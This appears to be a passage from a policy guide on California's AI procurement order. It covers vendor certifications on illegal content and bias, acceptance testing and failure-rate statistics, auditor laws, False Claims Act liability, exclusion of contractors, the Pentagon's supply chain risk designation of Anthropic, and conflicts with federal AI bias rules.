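| Anthropic | Bans tracking people's location or communications without consent | Bans election misinformation and personalised targeting of voters | Bans finding content for a government to censor |
| OpenAI | Bans building facial recognition databases without consent, and live biometric identification in public places for policing | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans interfering with people's human rights, in general terms |
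| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content |
| xAI | Bans violating a person's privacy | Not among the bans that City of Baltimore quotes | Bans pornographic depictions of real people |

Some of these rules are stricter than the order. The civil rights item seems to cover only unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic's and Google's rules refer to consent. Police with a warrant may lawfully track a suspect who has not consented, and a vendor that promised to follow Anthropic's public policy might be committing to prevent such tracking. OpenAI's ban on lobbying could be a problem for a department that wants help writing to Congress about a bill.

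Anthropic is also the only one of the four with a specific rule against government censorship, which is the closest to what "free speech" means in a list of civil liberties. The other developers may still refuse to help with censorship, but a vendor could not cite their policies as proof.

A developer's public policy may not include all the terms that apply to a particular customer. Anthropic has said it may adjust its restrictions for selected government customers, and other developers can also negotiate different terms. A vendor that cites a developer's policy should confirm that the policy applies to the product the vendor is selling to California.

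"Human autonomy" could mean several things, so a vendor should say which meaning it uses. For a benefits tool, the sensible meaning is probably that a person can overrule the software and an applicant can ask for a human decision.

#### When blocking content restricts speech

The order asks vendors to prevent illegal content and to protect free speech, but a filter that is good at blocking illegal content may also block lawful speech. A very strict filter might block requests to summarise a bill about child abuse, illustrate a leaflet on breast cancer, or help a survivor write a statement to a court.

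The legal line is not easy to draw either. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, fake pornographic images of real teenage girls. She expected platforms to report all of it anyway, which they can choose to do because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private businesses. Few vendors would want to host any such image, and a vendor could reasonably state that it blocks all AI-generated CSAM.

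A state department may have a constitutional problem if it runs public comments through a vendor's filter and the filter hides lawful criticism because it contains a sexual word. The vendor can help by measuring how often the filter blocks harmless text, letting the department adjust the settings for lawful content, and keeping blocked comments for a person to review. A statement that gives only the filter's success rate for blocking would leave out half of what the order covers.

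### A model answer on illegal content

Suppose a small company sells an image generator that state departments use to make posters. Asked about CSAM and NCII, it might write:

> We have zero tolerance for illegal content. We use industry-leading safeguards and comply with all applicable laws.

A purchasing officer could do little with this answer, because it names no product, safeguard or result. The company, which is invented along with its figures, could instead write something like the following.

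> This answer covers version 3.2 of our poster generator as of 1 November 2026. The same limits apply on our website, in our phone app and through our programming interface. We did not train the underlying image model. On 12 September, its developer confirmed in writing that it had compared the training images with lists of known CSAM and removed the matches. We have not checked this ourselves. Our tool is designed to refuse requests to undress or sexualise people in photographs. In October we sent it 1,200 such requests, using pictures of consenting adult volunteers, and it refused 1,188. We have fixed the cause of nine of the 12 failures and are working on the other three. We did not try to generate CSAM, because doing so could be a crime. We tested our CSAM prompt filter with the image generator switched off. The system locks an account after three refusals in a day, and a trained employee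 then reviews it. We report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. From January to October we locked 41 accounts and sent six reports. We attach the developer's letter and our test record. Our head of safety will send the state a new answer before we change the image model or add an editing feature.

Twelve failures may look worse to a buyer than "zero tolerance", and the company could reasonably fear losing the contract to a competitor that admits none. If DGS and CDT want answers like the second one, they will have to tell buyers not to mark a bidder down just for reporting failures.

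## Checking a vendor's statement and acting on a false one

A purchasing officer who receives the longer answer about the poster generator still has to decide whether to believe it. Paragraph 1 gives her no way to check, because Newsom asked for statements from companies rather than inspections of them. A former head of DGS has made one of the most detailed public criticisms of that approach.

### Daniel Kim's objection

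Daniel C. Kim ran DGS under two governors and is now director of procurement for the Weideman Group, a private firm. In *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, he welcomes much of the order but argues that no vendor can certify in advance that its tool is free of bias. Bias depends on how a department sets up a tool and what data it uses, so it can appear "under conditions nobody fully anticipated". He compares such a certification to a carmaker's promise that drivers won't crash.

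The hypothetical tool that ranks benefit applications by urgency shows what he means. Suppose the vendor tests it on complete applications typed in English and finds no bias. The department then adds a rule that ranks applications with missing documents lower. If Spanish-speaking applicants leave out documents more often because the instructions are badly translated, the rule will move them down the queue, even though the vendor's statement was true when it signed.

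This is a very good argument against certifying that a model is unbiased. It is weaker against the certification Newsom described, in which companies would explain their "policies and safeguards". A carmaker can state that the brakes passed a particular test, even though it can't promise that nobody will crash. But a buyer learns less from a statement about safeguards than from a reliable statement about results.

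Kim accepts that certifications are useful for setting expectations. They can also cover things a department cannot test. It would be risky for state staff to try to generate CSAM, even to check a filter, and they cannot see what a vendor lets its other customers do. Certifications also require little from the buyer, which matters for low-risk purchases that nobody would otherwise examine. If a signed answer turns out to be false, the state has a specific statement to hold the vendor to.

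Kim would have the state test each tool with the vendor before launch, audit it regularly afterwards, and review its logs, rather than rely on the vendor's word. A department without the staff to lead the testing could hire an independent adviser, as the state does on some construction projects.

### Checking the written answer

A buyer can check some statements before any formal testing. The table uses the invented answer from the poster company.

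| Statement | A possible check | What the buyer still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer compared its training images with lists of known CSAM | Read the developer's letter and ask the developer to confirm it | Whether the developer checked every image |
| The tool refused 1,188 of 1,200 requests to undress or sexualise people | Read the test record and ask how the company chose the requests | How the tool handles requests that nobody tried |
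| The system locks an account after three refusals in a day | Make three harmless requests that the tool should refuse, using a test account | Whether a locked-out user can simply open another account |
| The company sent six reports to NCMEC | Ask for the dates and confirmation of receipt, but not the images | How many reports it should have sent |

Checks like these mostly catch careless or invented answers. They reveal much less about how the tool will perform in a particular office.

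### Acceptance testing step by step

In user acceptance testing, the people who will use a system try it on realistic work before the department accepts it. Kim writes that it has been a core part of every major IT project he has worked on. He recommends a controlled environment that mirrors the real one, representative data, and measurable baselines in the contract. For the ranking tool, the process could go like this:

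1. The department defines a failure. For example, the tool fails if it puts an application in the bottom half of the queue when two caseworkers have independently marked it urgent. For bias, it fails if an application moves substantially when only the applicant's name or language changes.
2. The department puts the pass mark in the solicitation and the contract, and states what happens to the vendor's payment if the tool misses it.
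3. Staff draw recent applications at random, so that handwritten, incomplete and non-English ones appear about as often as they do in real work. The CIO should agree with CDT early on how to protect the personal data in them.
4. Caseworkers record their own judgments before they see the tool's ranking, so that it does not influence them.
5. The vendor and the department set up the tool exactly as staff will use it, with the same model version, prompts and rules, and run the cases.
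6. They investigate every failure and correct the cause. Then they test again with *new* cases, because the vendor may have adjusted the tool to pass the old ones.
7. The department accepts the tool, rejects it or limits its use, and keeps the results for comparison with later audits.

Kim expects AI agents to make this cheaper by writing test personas and unusual cases, which analysts would refine and approve. That should help a department find failures it would not have thought to look for. But invented cases are not a random sample of real applicants, so they can't show how often failures will happen.

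### How many tests are enough

A tool that passes all of its tests may still fail sometimes, but the department can calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

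Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a tool passes 100 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. A vendor needs about 300 tests without a failure to support a claim of "under 1%", because a tool with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass 300 in a row less than 5% of the time.

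One failure does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests needed to 473, and two failures raise it to 628. The poster company had 12 failures in 1,200 requests, or exactly 1%. If those requests were a fair sample, the upper limit on its true rate would be about 1.6%, so it should not promise "under 1%" either.

A low failure rate can still affect many people. If the benefits department received 20,000 applications a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 mistakes a month.

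The calculation also shows why small groups need their own tests. If only 30 of the 300 applications came from Spanish speakers, the limit for that group would be about 10%. To support "under 1%" separately for five language groups, the department would need about 1,500 clean tests. If two caseworkers each spent ten minutes on every case, 300 cases would take 100 hours of staff time and 1,500 would take 500. That may be worthwhile for a tool that decides whose application a caseworker reads first, but not for one that makes posters.

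#### Why the result does not carry over to new uses

The rule of three works only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases the tool will process. Rewording one application 300 times does not produce 300 independent tests, because a tool that handles the first version well will probably handle most of the others well too.

If the department later uses the tool for disability claims, the original tests give little evidence of how it will perform, because none involved medical records. A new model version or a new rule for missing documents can also change the failure rate. The test record should name the version, the settings and the group of applicants, and the department should test again when any of these changes substantially.

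The result also doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because a persistent user doesn't choose requests at random. Three hundred refusals of ordinary forbidden requests don't support a claim that such a user will fail 99% of the time.

### Audits and logs after launch

Kim's most urgent criticism is that the order is "silent on what happens after a system goes live". This is true of the certification paragraph, but California's existing rules already require contract managers to monitor GenAI output. They also require vendors of higher-risk tools to measure bias over time if the vendors have accepted the special contract terms. Kim's proposal would add a regular schedule, under which a department might, for example, audit a risk-scoring tool every quarter against a fresh sample of cases.

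Even a small sample would help. If a tool's failure rate had risen to 2%, a random sample of 100 cases would have about an 87% chance of including at least one failure. The department could then investigate with a larger sample.

Kim also wants logs that show how the tool reached a decision, which inputs mattered, and what would have changed the result. He adds that logs are useful only if someone reads them, so the state should define what triggers a review, such as a complaint, a statistical anomaly or a periodic sample. A language model's prompt, output and version are easy to record, but it is harder to tell which inputs mattered, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. Running the case again with one detail changed is more reliable. The existing special terms guarantee only security logs, so the contract should give the department enough access to run this test.

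### Evidence from New York and the White House commitments

No vendor has signed California's certification, so there is no evidence on it yet. The closest comparisons are promises that AI companies made to the White House and a New York City law that depends heavily on employers to disclose their AI tools.

#### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test these tools for bias every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tools, or risk civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audits measure only differences between groups defined by race and gender.

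The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A sample of 32 companies is too small to show how common violations are across the city, but the difference between 17 and one casts serious doubt on the city's checks. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

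The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law or might not use a covered tool, and an inspector who only looks at websites can't tell which.

New York City's law is stricter than the certification Newsom described because it requires an outside audit, but it still depends on employers to come forward. California has the same weakness, since bidders report their own GenAI. One advantage California has over New York City is that its contract managers work with the vendor and can ask to see the product.

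Government bodies also overlook some of the AI tools they use. City & State (2026) reported on a state review of how New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but the count doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

#### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research on bias. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator if the evidence was sufficient, and zero if it was insufficient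 or none was found.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study shows that, a year or more after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could not confirm much of what they had promised. This does not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises, because a zero means a lack of public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

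The White House commitments also carried no penalty, whereas a false statement in a California bid could have legal consequences, so vendors would have more reason to answer carefully. But Wang and colleagues found problems that a penalty would not fix. Many commitments were vague, and some didn't suit the companies that signed them. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role and that the public can verify. For California, that would mean asking a reseller what it knows about the model it sells, instead of asking it to vouch for training it never saw.

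California already combines company statements with outside checks in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind them. The law also gives government bodies power to verify what companies report. Paragraph 1 of the purchasing order includes company statements but not outside checks.

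### Outside auditors

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, GovOps will designate auditors, called independent verification organizations, for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text requires GovOps to publish the designation criteria by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), but Newsom moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027 in Executive Order N-9-26.

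GovOps must consider whether an auditing organization has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay for the work at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again may still have a reason to favor the company, so GovOps must also develop procedures for suspending organizations whose independence or competence is in doubt.

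The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of compliance with state law. GovOps must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow independence rules and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Newsom set an earlier deadline for this law too, 1 December 2027, for GovOps to finish the first part of the work.

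SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill also rules out any state endorsement of an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois went further in July by making annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier developers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law like SB 813, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom called California's framework the first in the nation.

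For the November report, Newsom asked GovOps to consider making outside checks compulsory for the largest developers. Ideas included placing verification organizations inside their laboratories and having these organizations verify the safety reports that companies already file. According to the Governor of California, GovOps proposed in the report that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes the standards as applying to "all AI developers", which could include many small vendors. These are recommendations, and the compulsory parts would need legislation.

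#### Whether any of this reaches state purchasing

None of this currently changes what bidders for state contracts must do. SB 813 contains no rule about bids or contracts, and the Governor's summary of the November report does not propose one. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission with formal links to state agencies that use or buy AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026*. The Legislature dropped the commission, but GovOps, which now has the job, is the parent agency of DGS and CDT.

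DGS and CDT could still make the connection themselves by letting a vendor attach a verification organization's report to its certification, or by requiring one for high-risk tools. Either step would probably have to wait until GovOps has published its criteria and designated the first organizations. Requiring a report could also exclude small vendors until there are enough verification organizations.

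Kim's objection would also apply to outside reports if the auditor examined only the vendor's standard product. The law refers to systems "in operation", so GovOps could favour auditors who can test a tool after a department has set it up. The benefits department would learn far more from such a report.

### Ending a contract and recovering money

A vendor may make a false statement without lying, either because it misunderstood the question or because a software update has since made a true answer false. The contract manager should usually begin by asking the vendor in writing for an explanation and a correction, and by switching off the affected feature if it could harm people in the meantime.

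State contracts normally allow the state to end the agreement if the vendor fails to perform, often after notice and a chance to fix the problem. A false certification can count as a breach if the contract incorporates the vendor's answer. Otherwise, the state may have to argue that the vendor misled it into signing, which is usually harder. DGS could avoid having to make that argument by making the certification part of the contract and requiring the vendor to keep it up to date.

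Ending the contract may also hurt the department, which will have to find another tool and possibly go back to sorting applications by hand. A right to withhold payment or demand a correction by a fixed date may be more useful than a right to terminate, because the department is more likely to use it.

#### The California False Claims Act

The California False Claims Act, which Rizzo and Buxton warned vendors about, covers a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberately ignoring the truth and recklessly disregarding it. A company is not liable for an honest mistake, but it can become liable if it later discovers that it submitted a false claim and does not tell the state within a reasonable time.

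The state can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose a department paid $400,000 for a tool, and a court found that a missing safeguard had made it worth $40,000 less. Triple damages would be $120,000, before penalties. The parties would probably argue about the $40,000, since it is hard to value a safeguard against an event that may never have happened.

The Attorney General can sue, and so can a private whistleblower, who receives a share of the money if the case succeeds. Whistleblower suits may be the most likely way for a false AI certification to be exposed, because the engineer who ran the tests knows whether the vendor's answer matches the results and a purchasing officer usually doesn't.

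The state would also have to show that the statement was material, meaning that it could naturally have influenced the decision to pay. Under the similar federal act, if officials kept paying when they knew a requirement had not been met, courts treat that as strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A certification that nobody reads would therefore give the state a weaker case in court, as well as being less useful in purchasing. Buyers should record how they used the vendor's answer, particularly if it affected the risk rating or the award.

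Vendors also have an incentive to be vague. The state would struggle to prove that "we use industry-leading safeguards" is false, but it could easily test "we lock an account after three refusals," so a vendor that gives the more useful answer takes a greater legal risk. DGS and CDT could reduce this incentive by asking every bidder specific questions.

### Keeping a company out of future contracts

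Under the contractor responsibility test, a department can reject a bidder as unfit for a particular purchase, generally after telling the company why and letting it reply. The company can still bid on later purchases. Excluding it from all state contracts for a period is more serious, and California's powers to do so are spread across statutes on particular kinds of misconduct.

Under the Iran Contracting Act, a company that makes a false certification about its business with Iran on a contract of $1 million or more faces a penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the contract, whichever is greater. It can also lose the contract and be barred from bidding for three years. No comparable penalty applies specifically to false statements about AI safeguards.

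Newsom addressed exclusion in paragraph 3 of Executive Order N-5-26, but for a different kind of misconduct. He asked GovOps to recommend any reforms needed to keep state bodies from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". That wording covers only companies that a court has ruled against. The reforms could include changes to the powers to suspend companies or make them ineligible.

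| Event | Would paragraph 3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A final court judgment that a company's tracking software broke a privacy law | Yes |
| A final judgment that a company discriminated against an employee, with no AI involved | Probably, because paragraph 3 is not limited to AI |
| A default judgment against a company that did not defend itself | Unclear, because the court may not have examined the evidence |
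| A temporary order that stops a practice until trial | Probably not, because the judge has usually decided only that a violation is likely |
| A regulator's fine | Probably not, unless a court upholds it |
| A settlement in which the company admits nothing | Almost certainly not |
| A pending lawsuit, such as those by Virginia and Oregon over Grok | No |

This cautious standard would prevent officials from excluding a company because of a news report or a political dispute, and the company would already have had a chance to answer the accusation in court. But privacy cases often take years, which would delay any exclusion, and many end in a settlement. A company with enough money could keep settling cases and never fall under paragraph 3, while a smaller company that lost a single case at trial would.

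The standard could also be too broad. A very large employer may lose an occasional discrimination case without being a dangerous software supplier. Newsom did not say how serious a violation must be, how long an exclusion should last, or whether a judgment against a subsidiary counts against its parent. The words "as applicable" give GovOps some room to deal with these questions. Freedom of speech, one of the examples, may rarely matter because constitutional speech protections mostly restrict governments, not private companies.

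Paragraph 3 also does not match the three subjects of the certification. It doesn't mention illegal content, so a judgment over CSAM would count only if the court had also found a violation of privacy or civil liberties. A false certification would not be enough either, even if the state won a false claims case, because the court would have decided that the company obtained public money dishonestly, not that it undermined anyone's rights.

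GovOps does not appear to have published any recommendations under paragraph 3. Cleary Gottlieb describes the task as advising on the suspension and ineligibility of contractors, and Pillsbury adds "debarment", a common term for exclusion that Newsom did not use. Under either description, GovOps's role is to advise, and purchasing officers gain no new power from the paragraph. An officer who learns that a bidder has lost a privacy case can consider it only as far as the existing responsibility rules allow.

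## Handling conflicts with federal rules

Paragraph 2 of Newsom's order deals with companies that the federal government has excluded but California still wants to buy from. Morgan Lewis reads it as a reaction to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Paragraph 3 covers companies that California itself may want to exclude.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its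 restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but would not let a vendor hold a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

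Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

Akin explains that the statutes define a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label and, as of September, the only one.

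Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes with different routes for judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026).

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
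| Effect | Cancels this designation and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic; blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's directive | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |
| Still open | The government's appeal from an earlier, temporary order, as of October | Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case, as of November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had backed away from the main point, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. They conceded that Claude was no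 riskier than any other "black box" model and instead cited a lack of "trust". Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to end its contracts lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

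The courts' views of the facts are closer than the results suggest, because a company with no access to a delivered model can still build limits into the next version. The courts' views of the First Amendment are harder to reconcile, since the judges considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for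 that prediction, and the full court could still reach the same result after a rehearing.

### How paragraph 2 works

Under the State of California's order, the process has three steps:

1. The state's chief information security officer, who works at CDT, must review "any new designations of companies as supply chain risks by the federal government".
2. The officer decides whether the designation is "improper".
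3. If it is, DGS and CDT must jointly issue guidance ensuring that departments can "continue to easily procure from that company".

If the officer finds the designation proper, paragraph 2 requires nothing more. It does not tell departments to stop buying.

Newsom did not define "improper", which matters in the Anthropic case because a security officer is badly placed to judge whether a defence secretary was punishing a critic. The officer would do better to assess only whether a product endangers state systems, which the officer is well qualified to do. For example, the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse military tasks, but that matters little to a state office that wants help with a newsletter. On security grounds, the officer could conclude that California has no reason to avoid Claude, without taking a side between the two courts.

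The guidance would mostly remove doubt about what departments can already do. The designation statutes restrict federal purchases, so a department that spends state money on its own systems doesn't need CDT's permission to buy from a designated company. But a cautious purchasing officer might avoid the company anyway, and written guidance would make the purchase easier to defend. The company would still have to win the contract under the usual rules.

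#### Whether the Anthropic designation is "new"

The Pentagon notified Anthropic of both designations before Newsom signed the order on 30 March. "New" most naturally means "made after the order", which would exclude both designations.

However, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in the first week of June. Anthropic could argue that this was a new decision and that paragraph 2 therefore applies. The reaffirmation is probably better read as a refusal to withdraw the old designation, though it would be odd for Newsom to respond to the Anthropic case with a paragraph that could not apply to Anthropic.

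The officer doesn't have to settle the point, because the last sentence of paragraph 2 also allows the officer to review "other federal procurement changes" that may improperly restrict purchasing. The review is optional and can lead only to a recommended response, but it is broad enough to cover the consequences of an older designation or a new federal contract clause.

As of December 2026, there was no public report of a review under paragraph 2 and no public guidance. California had kept buying Claude under a separate agreement with Anthropic, so a review would have changed little in practice.

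#### Federal money and federal systems

CDT and DGS can give guidance only on matters that the state controls. Suppose the federal government has designated the developer of the model behind a tool that a department wants to buy. The department's freedom depends on who pays and where the tool will run:

- If state money pays for a tool on a state system, the department can follow California's guidance.
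- If a federal grant pays for part of it, the department generally follows California's purchasing rules but must also obey the grant's conditions. Federal grant rules already forbid recipients to spend grant money on certain Huawei and ZTE equipment. A similar condition on an AI company would bind the department whatever CDT thought of the designation. Morgan Lewis warns that a different state decision on a federally funded contract could lead to a constitutional challenge.
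- If the tool will handle federal data or connect to a federal system, the federal owner sets the security terms. A state tax office that receives data from the Internal Revenue Service has to meet that agency's requirements.

A reseller with Pentagon contracts may have to keep Claude out of that work, so it should separate its military and state teams before it offers Claude to California. Hegseth's wider ban could have forced such a reseller to choose between the Pentagon and California. Lin's ruling removed that ban, and no other part of the litigation affects state suppliers as directly.

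### What each government asks about bias

A vendor that sells to both California and the federal government has to answer questions about different kinds of "bias". California does not define "harmful bias", but mentions it alongside civil rights, and the state's existing contract terms forbid GenAI that discriminates. The federal rules mainly concern ideological slant in a model's answers.

Those rules began with Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025. He told agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December on what vendors must document and disclose.

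The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard AI contract clause. Its first draft, in March, gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. GSA dropped both in June, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and others still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

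GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules made before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The federal terms in the table come from Crowell's analysis of the June draft, except for the Pentagon's rule on lawful use. A bidder should check each term against the October clause.

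| Subject | California | Federal government | Can one approach satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Vendor is liable for hallucinations that harm its work for the state | Model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty | Yes, with one set of tests |
| Monitoring | Vendors of higher-risk tools measure bias over time | Vendor keeps improving how it detects and reduces bias | Yes, if the tests include both unequal treatment and political slant |
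| Training on government data | Allowed with express written permission | Prohibited | Yes, if the vendor never does it |
| Documentation | State can request test methods and underlying data for higher-risk tools | Vendor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets | Needs separate contract wording |
| Products covered | All GenAI, including image generators | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Needs a separate statement of what each answer covers |
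| Default instructions to the model | Order asks how the vendor reduces harmful bias | Vendor must not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas" | Usually, but some products may need separate settings |
| Limits on customers | Order asks about safeguards against civil rights violations | Pentagon requires "any lawful use"; GSA limits its licence to the contract's scope | Depends on how broad the vendor's promise is |

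The GSA draft also sorts companies into roles based on whether they develop a model, host it, adapt it, or deliver the finished service. A small vendor could use the same roles in its California statement to show which safeguards are its own and which are its supplier's.

Under the June draft, a federal vendor pays the cost of removing its system only if the agency gives it specific written notice of a problem, the vendor fails to fix it, and the agency ends the contract for that reason. California's general GenAI terms have no matching procedure for complaints about bias, so a vendor may not get the same warning.

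#### An example with default instructions

Suppose a vendor finds that the nurses in its writing assistant's stories are nearly always women and the engineers nearly always men. The vendor adds a hidden instruction to vary the characters' sex. A state office could regard this as a sensible way to reduce stereotyping.

If the model applied the same instruction to history and described some signers of the US Constitution as women, it would violate the federal principle on historical accuracy, and the answer would be just as useless to California. The vendor can solve most of the problem by limiting the instruction to fiction and other open-ended requests.

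The vendor should also disclose the instruction. Under Executive Order 14319, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. If a federal agency still objected, the vendor could offer it a version with the instruction switched off. The vendor would then need to test each version separately and tell each government which one it was buying.

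#### Where a real contradiction could arise

Nothing in California's current wording requires a vendor to break the federal rules. A vendor can explain its safeguards honestly regardless of what it has promised the federal government. But DGS and CDT could create a conflict if they required particular results.

The fraud-detection tool flagged one group of applicants more often than another. If California required equal flag rates for every racial group, the quickest way to comply would be to set a different threshold for each race. Treating individuals differently by race invites a challenge under federal civil rights law, which expressly forbids employers to adjust job test scores by race. A requirement to find and correct the cause of the gap, such as a badly translated form, would avoid most of that risk.

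Vendors can also create a conflict themselves. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that tells California "no customer may use our models for mass surveillance" could not honestly agree to that term. It could agree if it described only its safeguards against *unlawful* surveillance, which seem to be all that California's order asks for. A vendor with a stricter policy, like Anthropic's, can still describe it to California, but should name the products and customers it applies to.

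### Federal action against state AI laws

A federal purchasing rule doesn't cancel a state one unless federal law preempts the state rule, that is, overrides it under the Constitution.

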